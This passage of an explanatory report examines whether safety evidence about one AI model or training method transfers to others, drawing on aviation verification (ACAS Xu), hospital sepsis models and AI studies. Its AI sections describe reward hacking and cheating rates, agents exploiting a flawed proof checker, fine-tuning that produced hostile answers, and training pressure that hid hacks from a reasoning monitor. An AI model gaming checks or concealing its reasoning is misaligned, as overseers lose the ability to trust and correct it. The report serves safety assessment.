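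Miller and colleagues also found that the relation is weaker for some artificial corruptions of small photographs and for a collection of tissue slides in which the new data come from a different hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relation can reverse, so that the model with the better ordinary score can do worse under new conditions. Wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which are details of the input unrelated to the right answer, are enough to cause this. A model with enough freedom can use those details to memorise the wrong labels. For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error.

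Medical records meet both conditions, because doctors sometimes mislabel messages and messages contain signatures, phone models and appointment numbers. The clinic therefore could not assume that its sorter follows the line. It would first have to test several earlier models at the second clinic and plot the results. That would be a study in itself, although later models would need less testing.

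The results of Miller and McCoy are compatible. A line through models whose accuracy varies widely predicts much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one. McCoy's copies differed by only 1.2 percentage points on the standard test, so such a line would predict almost the same result for all of them, and their differences would appear as scatter around it. Miller and colleagues also measured average accuracy over a whole data set, whereas McCoy and colleagues looked at the inputs on which a particular shortcut fails. A claim about average accuracy can therefore rest partly on earlier models, but a safety claim usually concerns a few inputs that have serious consequences and hardly affect the average.

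### Small changes to training in current models

Approving a method also requires deciding what counts as the same method. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows how much a small change can matter. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave practically no such answers.

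In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user in each one asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared. An auditor who checked only the code in the two training sets could not have told which one damaged the model's general behaviour. Each developer sets its own rules on whether a customer's fine-tuning leads to a new assessment.

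However, the damage follows a pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the model answers some questions badly and others normally. They varied the learning schedule, hoping that training would settle on a different solution that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better in general, but found no convincing case. They also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

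This is modest evidence for approving methods. It suggests that the same starting model and data may produce fairly repeatable results, which a developer might one day forecast without a full test. It also means that the starting model is part of the method, because the same fine-tuning data may have a different effect if a supplier replaces that model.

A change in training can also make a model harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Google analysed an existing small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning.

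Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the real number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

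The comparison run makes it likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Suppose a regulator had approved Google's method because a monitor reads the reasoning and catches every hack the model mentions. The monitor would have missed about one hack in nine at the beginning of this run and more than one in three at the end, while its records would have shown fewer hacks. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors. If a regulator approves such a policy, somebody still has to verify that the developer followed it in each training run, because the model's visible behaviour may not reveal a lapse.

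### Cheating rates among released models

Outsiders can now use public tests to compare released models, including several from the same developer. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that it funds itself. One of them uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, engage in reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these results, among others.

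| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Anthropic's two models cheat at the same rate, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats about 15 times as often as either. A customer who had tested Claude Opus 5.5 and assumed that Gemini 3.8 Flash would behave similarly, because both are current products from leading developers, would have been badly wrong. The comparison can't show the effect of the training method alone, since outsiders don't know how the companies' training differs. This is part of the difficulty for buyers and regulators, who can learn little from a product's name about which parts of its training it shares with another product.

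More closely related models can be much more alike. Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rates of any models tested. In this case, evidence from one version would have applied well to the next, but nobody could have known that without testing both.

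Gray Swan argues that reward hacking is often a habit from training, because a model that earns rewards for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes its view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of larger problems where more is at stake. If the habit does come from training, it makes sense for an auditor to inspect the training environments. Several models trained with the same exploitable check may all learn the same habit, and fixing the check may change the next model a great deal.

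The measured rate also depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, against 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. On both tests, Claude cheats far less often than Grok, which scores 78% on CheatBench. Large differences between models therefore seem to carry over from one set of tasks to another better than the percentages do. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so the rate in a real deployment may also differ.

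Even a single model can behave in different ways. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and word of it spread through the agents' shared library. Nine agents deliberately exploited the flaw, and another five held back at first but joined in after seeing others get ahead. Twenty-four refused, some of whom reported the cheating, and the other 62 never noticed the flaw.

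Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) used it. The agents could see each other's work, so their choices were not independent, and the rate might be quite different for an agent working alone. Still, a tester who had watched only one agent refuse would have learned very little about the model. Testers need repeated trials to characterise one finished system, before asking whether other models trained by the same method behave similarly.

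### How many models it takes to approve a method

The arithmetic of testing gives a sense of what it would cost to approve a method from test results alone. A claim about one message sorter needs a single rate, such as fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 messages. A claim about the method needs two, for example that at least 99 in 100 of the sorters it produces fail on fewer than 1 message in 10,000. Each trained model now counts as one trial. By the 3/p rule, the developer would have to train about 300 sorters and find no bad one among them:

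3 / 0.01 = 300 models, and 300 × 30,000 = 9 million messages

Doctors would have to check the answers of all 300 models, which is as much work as testing 300 products separately. Approving the method therefore saves work only if the developer later releases more than 300 models, and up to 1 in 100 of those could still be bad. Testing 100 models, the number McCoy and colleagues trained, would support a limit of only about 3 bad models in 100.

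The calculation also assumes that the training method stays the same and that each new model is a random draw from it. That is realistic for a company that fine-tunes the same small model for hundreds of clinics. But a frontier developer releases only a handful of models a year and changes the data, the size and the training between them. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successive products gives a one in five chance that a fourth model falls short after three good ones, and the changes between models make that figure optimistic.

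Developers nevertheless use earlier models as evidence, together with tests of the new one. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 includes an appendix that cites the model's continuity with its predecessors as evidence that it lacks the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative) and doesn't hide its reasoning in a private code. This kind of argument is reasonable for abilities that grow gradually from one model to the next, but weaker for habits such as reward hacking, which a change in the training environments can introduce or remove within one generation.

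The record of a method's past models is most useful for predicting ordinary performance. On a task like that of the 100 BERT copies, a developer could predict the next copy's standard score to within about a percentage point. Where Miller's line holds, the developer could also predict its average score in a new setting. But the developer can't tell from the record which of several equally successful rules the next model has learned, so every model needs the tests that distinguish those rules. Much of what carries over between models is the list of things to check, because running an existing test on the next copy takes far less work than discovering the weakness it tests for.

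That list is never complete. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist. Any approval that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have depended on a property that no one had measured in that model or its predecessors.

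## Aircraft: proofs and error bounds obtained before flight

Waymo could gather much of its safety record with passengers on board, because most car crashes are minor. The developer of an airliner has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit before the first passenger flight, and test flights alone cannot show that the limit is met. Engineers have therefore tried two ways of establishing a learned component's behaviour in advance. One is a mathematical proof that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some range. The other is a statistical bound, an upper limit on how often the component will fail in use, calculated from its errors on a sample.

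### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to advise whether its own aircraft should turn. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers trained neural networks to replace the table, and these took up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that an early prototype of these networks would give sound advice.

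Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

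Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between any two tested points.

### How a solver covers every input

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of internal unit. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total along if it is positive, in which case the unit is on. Otherwise the unit is off and passes along zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, an old and efficient procedure, can then check whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output.

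A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for inputs x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. There are three cases:

- The first unit is on and the second is off. Then x is positive and y = x, which is at most 1.
- The first unit is off and the second is on. Then x is negative and y = −x, which is again at most 1.
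- Both units are at their switching point, so x and y are zero.

No case breaks the limit, so the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the range were only 0.2 to 1, the second unit would always be off and there would be no need to split the problem into cases.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, therefore puts off splitting units into their two cases. It starts from values that satisfy the linear equations but may break the on-off rule at some units, and corrects those units one by one. It splits a unit only after five corrections have failed. It also narrows the range of values that each unit can take, which often leaves a unit only one possible state. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split only about a tenth of the units.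 The problem is NP-complete, however, so some queries may still take impossibly long.

### What Reluplex proved

One of the ten properties concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's nose and flying almost directly towards it. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in an average of 11 minutes each.

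| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder just ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
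| Slower intruder just ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
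| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Faraway intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, disproved 36 and ran out of time on five. Excluding the timeouts, this took about ten days of computing.

Proofs take much longer for larger regions of inputs. Katz and colleagues also checked how far the inputs could move from a chosen point before the advice changed. For one such point, the proof that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could move by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could move by up to 0.1.

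### What the proofs leave out

A proof of this kind covers every input in a region, for one fixed set of weights. It holds for every copy of the network in every aircraft, so it saves repeated work just as a vehicle type approval does. It does not carry over to a retrained network. The false result for "weak left" exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The new weights would need new proofs for all the properties, including those the old network had satisfied.

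The property may also be the wrong one. When 35 networks failed the second property, Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The property about the approaching intruder has a different weakness, because at the stated speeds the two aircraft would reach each other in less than a second. The proof rules out an absurd reply at that point, but whether the aircraft avoid a collision depends on the advice they received much earlier.

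A proof that no collision occurs would have to include how the aircraft move, how quickly they respond and how each new advisory depends on the one before. Such proofs are a separate line of research with its own annual contest, which *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al.) distinguishes from contests that examine a network alone. Sensors leave another gap, because if the radar gives the wrong distance, the network may respond correctly to a situation that does not exist.

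Rounding also leaves some doubt about the proofs. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact fractions would be far slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. The aircraft's computer also rounds, possibly differently. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verification tools, found inputs for which a network violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

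### How far verification tools reach now

The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest round, 13 tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 queries. Three tools answered every query, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47. A job that took Reluplex more than ten days now takes less than six hours, partly because of better hardware. A developer who retrained the networks could therefore repeat every proof on the same day.

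For other networks, the results depend on design as well as size. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 of its properties, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The same tool solved only 123 of 200 queries on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, even though each pixel could change by no more than one step of brightness. Today's language models are also based on transformers, but the ones in the competition were deliberately shallow and narrow, and classified only about 60% of images correctly.

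Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This may be a breakthrough or a bug, and the scoring does not settle which. A reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the queries for which they could find one. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, including the winner, which gave one alongside more than 3,000 correct answers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. A certification authority would have good reason to ask for the same, since otherwise it has to trust the verifier as well as the network.

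The benchmark closest to the clinic's message sorter consists of two small networks that classify sentences, one of them for medical chatbots. Another model first turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew a box around the points for those versions, and asked whether every point in the box received the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist such changes. However, a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a patient may phrase the message in a way that falls outside it.

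Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to withstand very small changes, was right on 84% of ordinary images, and a tool could prove its answer stable for 66%. When its developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that a model needs to be verified only once unless it changes, and they suggest incremental methods for products that developers update regularly. The competition's new file format could help, because it lets a property refer to more than one network. In principle, a tool could then prove that an updated network's output never differs from the old one's by more than a stated amount within a region, and the old proofs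 would still apply to the updated network there if they had enough margin. Katz and colleagues had tried a similar comparison between two copies of a network, but could complete it only for small networks.

### Extending the guarantee to general AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should seek guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

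- A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
- A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

In the ACAS Xu work, Reluplex is the verifier and each property is a specification. The work uses almost no world model, because the properties only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. A specification such as "the aircraft never collide" would require one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete world model, only one that covers every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by overestimating what could happen. For aircraft, this could mean allowing the intruder to make any turn its wings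 can withstand. The UK research agency ARIA has taken up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can write such a model for most of the harms people worry about, because physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very difficult to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these practical limits for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology, where proving that something is harmless would require quantum chemistry and an understanding of genetic material whose function is still unknown.

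One advocate replied under Dickson's post that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. The advocate also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, a forecast that was, if anything, too cautious. But a better prover helps only with the verifier. Dickson's objection concerns the world model, and a flawless proof from a wrong model gives no protection. Another commenter favours software that comes with its own proof but still found the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

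A more modest proposal is to replace the network with ordinary program code. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a method that examines a trained network, writes code for the algorithm the network has learned, and proves the code correct. The demonstration used a network that adds numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not only those in the training data. This avoids much of Dickson's objection, because arithmetic has complete rules. It is harder to see how to specify correct behavior for a model that answers patients' questions. The speaker nevertheless wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of medicines without them.

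ACAS Xu suited this kind of proof unusually well because its networks had only five inputs and engineers could derive the properties to be proved from an existing table of correct answers. A network that processes images from a camera in the aircraft's nose has far more inputs and no such table.

### Error bounds for a landing camera

A vision-based landing system must find the runway in a camera image, but no formula defines the set of all pictures that contain a runway. Researchers have partly avoided this problem by training a second network to generate pictures. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins such a generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. This reduces the input from thousands of pixels to four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent variations in the scene. Nine verification tools answered all 60 queries. The proofs cover every picture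 the generator can produce, but these may not include some real conditions, such as a wet taxiway at dusk.

The alternative is to estimate how often the system fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean studied landing guidance as an example of what they call learning assurance. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) builds on that work and gives illustrative failure limits. Failing to detect the runway might be tolerable once in 10,000 approaches, because other systems check the result, a wrong position once in 10 million, and a wrong pitch angle once in a billion.

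A low error rate on the training images is weak evidence by itself, because training selects a model that does well on exactly those images. A generalisation bound corrects for this. For one model chosen beforehand, the chance that its error rate on n independent examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). If training could have produced any of M models, the chance that at least one of them looks this much too good is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to δ gives, with confidence 1 − δ:

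true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

M, the number of models that training could have produced, measures complexity. The larger M is, the more examples the developer needs before a low training error is good evidence of a low true error. The next table applies the formula at 95% confidence, with a margin of one percentage point between the training error and the true error.

| Models that the training could have produced | Examples needed |
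|---|---|
| One, chosen before anyone saw the examples | 15,000 |
| 100 candidates | 38,000 |
| Any network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits, the size of one ACAS Xu network | 1.4 billion |
| Any network with 1 million such weights | 111 billion |

Tighter measures of complexity reduce the larger figures, but using fresh examples is much easier in practice. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep a certification set that the developers never see. Because the network is fixed before it is tested on this set, the bound no longer depends on the network's size. If the network makes no mistakes on the set, the 3/p rule applies, and a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches requires testing on about 30,000 approaches.

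The images that a camera records during one approach count as a single trial, because they show the same runway in the same light. Ten aircraft each flying 20 approaches a day would need five months to complete enough trials. For the limit of 1 in 10 million they would need about 400 years, so designers give the learned part a limited task and use conventional systems to check it.

Developers can reuse the certification set for later versions, but, as with retests of the reactor software, each further attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass. To keep that risk at 5% over 100 attempts, the set would need about 76,000 approaches instead of 30,000, which is still far fewer than collecting 30,000 new ones for each version. The larger set is enough only if the developers learn nothing beyond whether each version passed. If they also see which approaches a version failed, they can train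 the next version on them, and the set is no longer fresh.

### Why the bound stops at the edge of the operating domain

The formula assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the approaches in service. Durand and colleagues therefore want the operational design domain to list the conditions of use, such as location, weather, time of day and type of runway, with the expected proportions of each. The proportions matter as much as the list. Suppose a detector misses the runway once in 100,000 ordinary approaches but once in 500 when the sun is low. At an airport where the sun is low in 1% of approaches, it fails about once in 33,000 approaches and meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. At an airport where the sun is low in 20% of them, it fails about once in 2,500, four times the limit, although both airports are within the listed conditions.

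The bound does not apply outside the listed conditions. EASA and Daedalean proposed a tool, the distribution discriminator, for judging whether a data set covers the intended domain. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a numerical indicator for the same purpose. A network for landing has a great many artificial neurons, but Durand and colleagues note that the indicator was limited to a single neuron without an on-off rule.

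Simulation can provide more approaches and concentrate on the dangerous ones. Durand and colleagues vary conditions in a simulator, look for those in which the system fails, and weight each failure by how often its conditions occur in service. This requires far fewer runs than random sampling. The result depends on the simulator, so they want flight tests to confirm that simulated pictures resemble real ones closely enough.

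Durand and colleagues' framework is for approving a finished network, mostly without examining how it was developed. They argue that developers can train many different models from the same data, so approval should depend on the weights and the certification set. EASA's learning assurance also covers the training process, and it requires verifying the trained model both before and after engineers install it in the aircraft's software. The hundred copies of BERT support Durand and colleagues' argument, since an identical procedure produced models that behaved very differently. Checking the process can still catch faults that a test set shares with the training data, such as wrong labels or a missing type of runway.

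### Where the rules stand

DO-178C, the current rules for airborne software, requires developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and the tests that check that code, and to show that there is no extra code. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. Tambon and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found no certification method for machine-learned software.

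The rules are less demanding where a failure matters less. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, examined a hypothetical network that reads signs beside runways and taxiways, and considered three uses for it:

- It reads the signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them. A failure has little effect, so the system falls under level D, the least demanding of the four levels from A to D.
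- It warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if there is no reaction. This could fall under level C.
- It steers an aircraft without a pilot. This falls under level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that the network can meet the existing rules at level D, which mainly require testing and reviews of the requirements. They trained and tested it on 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 frames from videos that pilots filmed. The target was 95% precision in clear weather. For the higher levels, they could only describe the gaps and suggest ways to fill them. Level D approval would therefore be of little help to a developer who wanted to use the same network to steer.

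A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA has issued guidance for systems that assist or work alongside people, followed by proposals on AI trustworthiness. Its roadmap began with assistance to the crew, moved on to closer collaboration between people and machines from 2025, and put full autonomy after 2035. Both the standard and the guidance allow frozen networks, which stop learning before they are used. Durand and colleagues rule out any model that keeps learning in flight, because nobody would have verified the version in use.

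EASA did not expect to certify a learned system before 2025, six years after work on the standard began. The ACAS Xu networks were a prototype and the sign reader was a case study, so neither provides a measured time from application to certificate, but their technical work can be compared. Proofs for a small network now take hours and a statistical test of a modest claim takes months, while work on the rules for which of these an authority will accept has taken years.

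## Medical software: testing again in each hospital, or approving changes in advance

Machine-learned software reached patients while aviation authorities were still working out how to certify it. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,247 devices that use AI, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Hospitals also run prediction models that come with their patient-record software. One of these, which warns of sepsis, did much worse in a new hospital than its developer had reported.

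### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

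In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

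The next table shows what happened with an alert at any score of 6 or more. The counts follow from the published totals.

| | Alert | No alert | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and the same number of alerts placed at random would have caught 18% of the cases. Only 12% of the model's alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In many of the cases the model caught, doctors had already acted. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

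Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising cases that doctors had already spotted. The Michigan researchers excluded the model's scores from after a clinician intervened.

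Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic's figure applied to sepsis as doctors bill and treat it, but hospitals wanted a warning before doctors knew a patient had it.

Epic disputed the study, saying that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. This doesn't contradict the Michigan study, which did not measure deaths. However,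 such an association can have other causes.

Results varied widely in later tests at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs for this first version from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did slightly worse than a coin toss in one study and matched Epic's best figure in another.

### A second version, tuned to each hospital

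The first version used the same fixed weights in every hospital. The second, which Epic released in November 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on data from its own past patients. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own records. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

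| Health system | Visits | Length of study | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4 months | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 36,211 | 17 months | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 54,420 | 2 months | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 12½ months | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

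The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, so a hospital could reasonably expect an improvement from switching. But it couldn't rely on another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. Sepsis that starts before admission seems easier to predict than sepsis that starts during a hospital stay, and Michigan and Oregon had more of the second kind. Both sites were also specialist centres with sicker patients.

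How soon a hospital runs blood counts also affects how well the model works. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches only about 42% of the total.

Even if a model were equally accurate at every hospital, the share of its alerts that were false would differ with how common the disease was. In Oregon, about 64 of every 1,000 patients in the study had sepsis. The model caught 38 of them and raised false alarms for about 112 of the other 936, so about one alert in four was right. At MetroHealth, 18 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. With the same accuracy as in Oregon, the model would have caught 11 of them and raised about 118 false alarms, so one alert in 12 would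 have been right. The model did better than that at MetroHealth because it was better there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

The study has a weakness that is hard to avoid once a model is in use. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also could not show how the model performs without local tuning, or whether it saves lives.

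A prediction for a fifth hospital rests on four data points, one per hospital, however many patients each one includes. A standard 95% prediction interval for the fifth hospital's AUC, calculated from the other four, runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but it shows why a study of 227,091 visits can measure performance precisely at four hospitals and still give little information about performance at the next.

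### Why doctors and statisticians want repeated tests

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models, like the sepsis model, did worse on external data. Almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that such results are to be expected, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. For example, a model for deaths from COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on the same kind of prediction interval, deaths in a new place could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly twice the number the model predicted.

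Differences in measurement can produce a good score for the wrong reason. One network seemed to detect hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared only patients with similar characteristics, such as age and weight, and similar scan details, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order. The network had apparently relied on who gets scanned, how and on which machine, so it would be of little use in a hospital with different routines.

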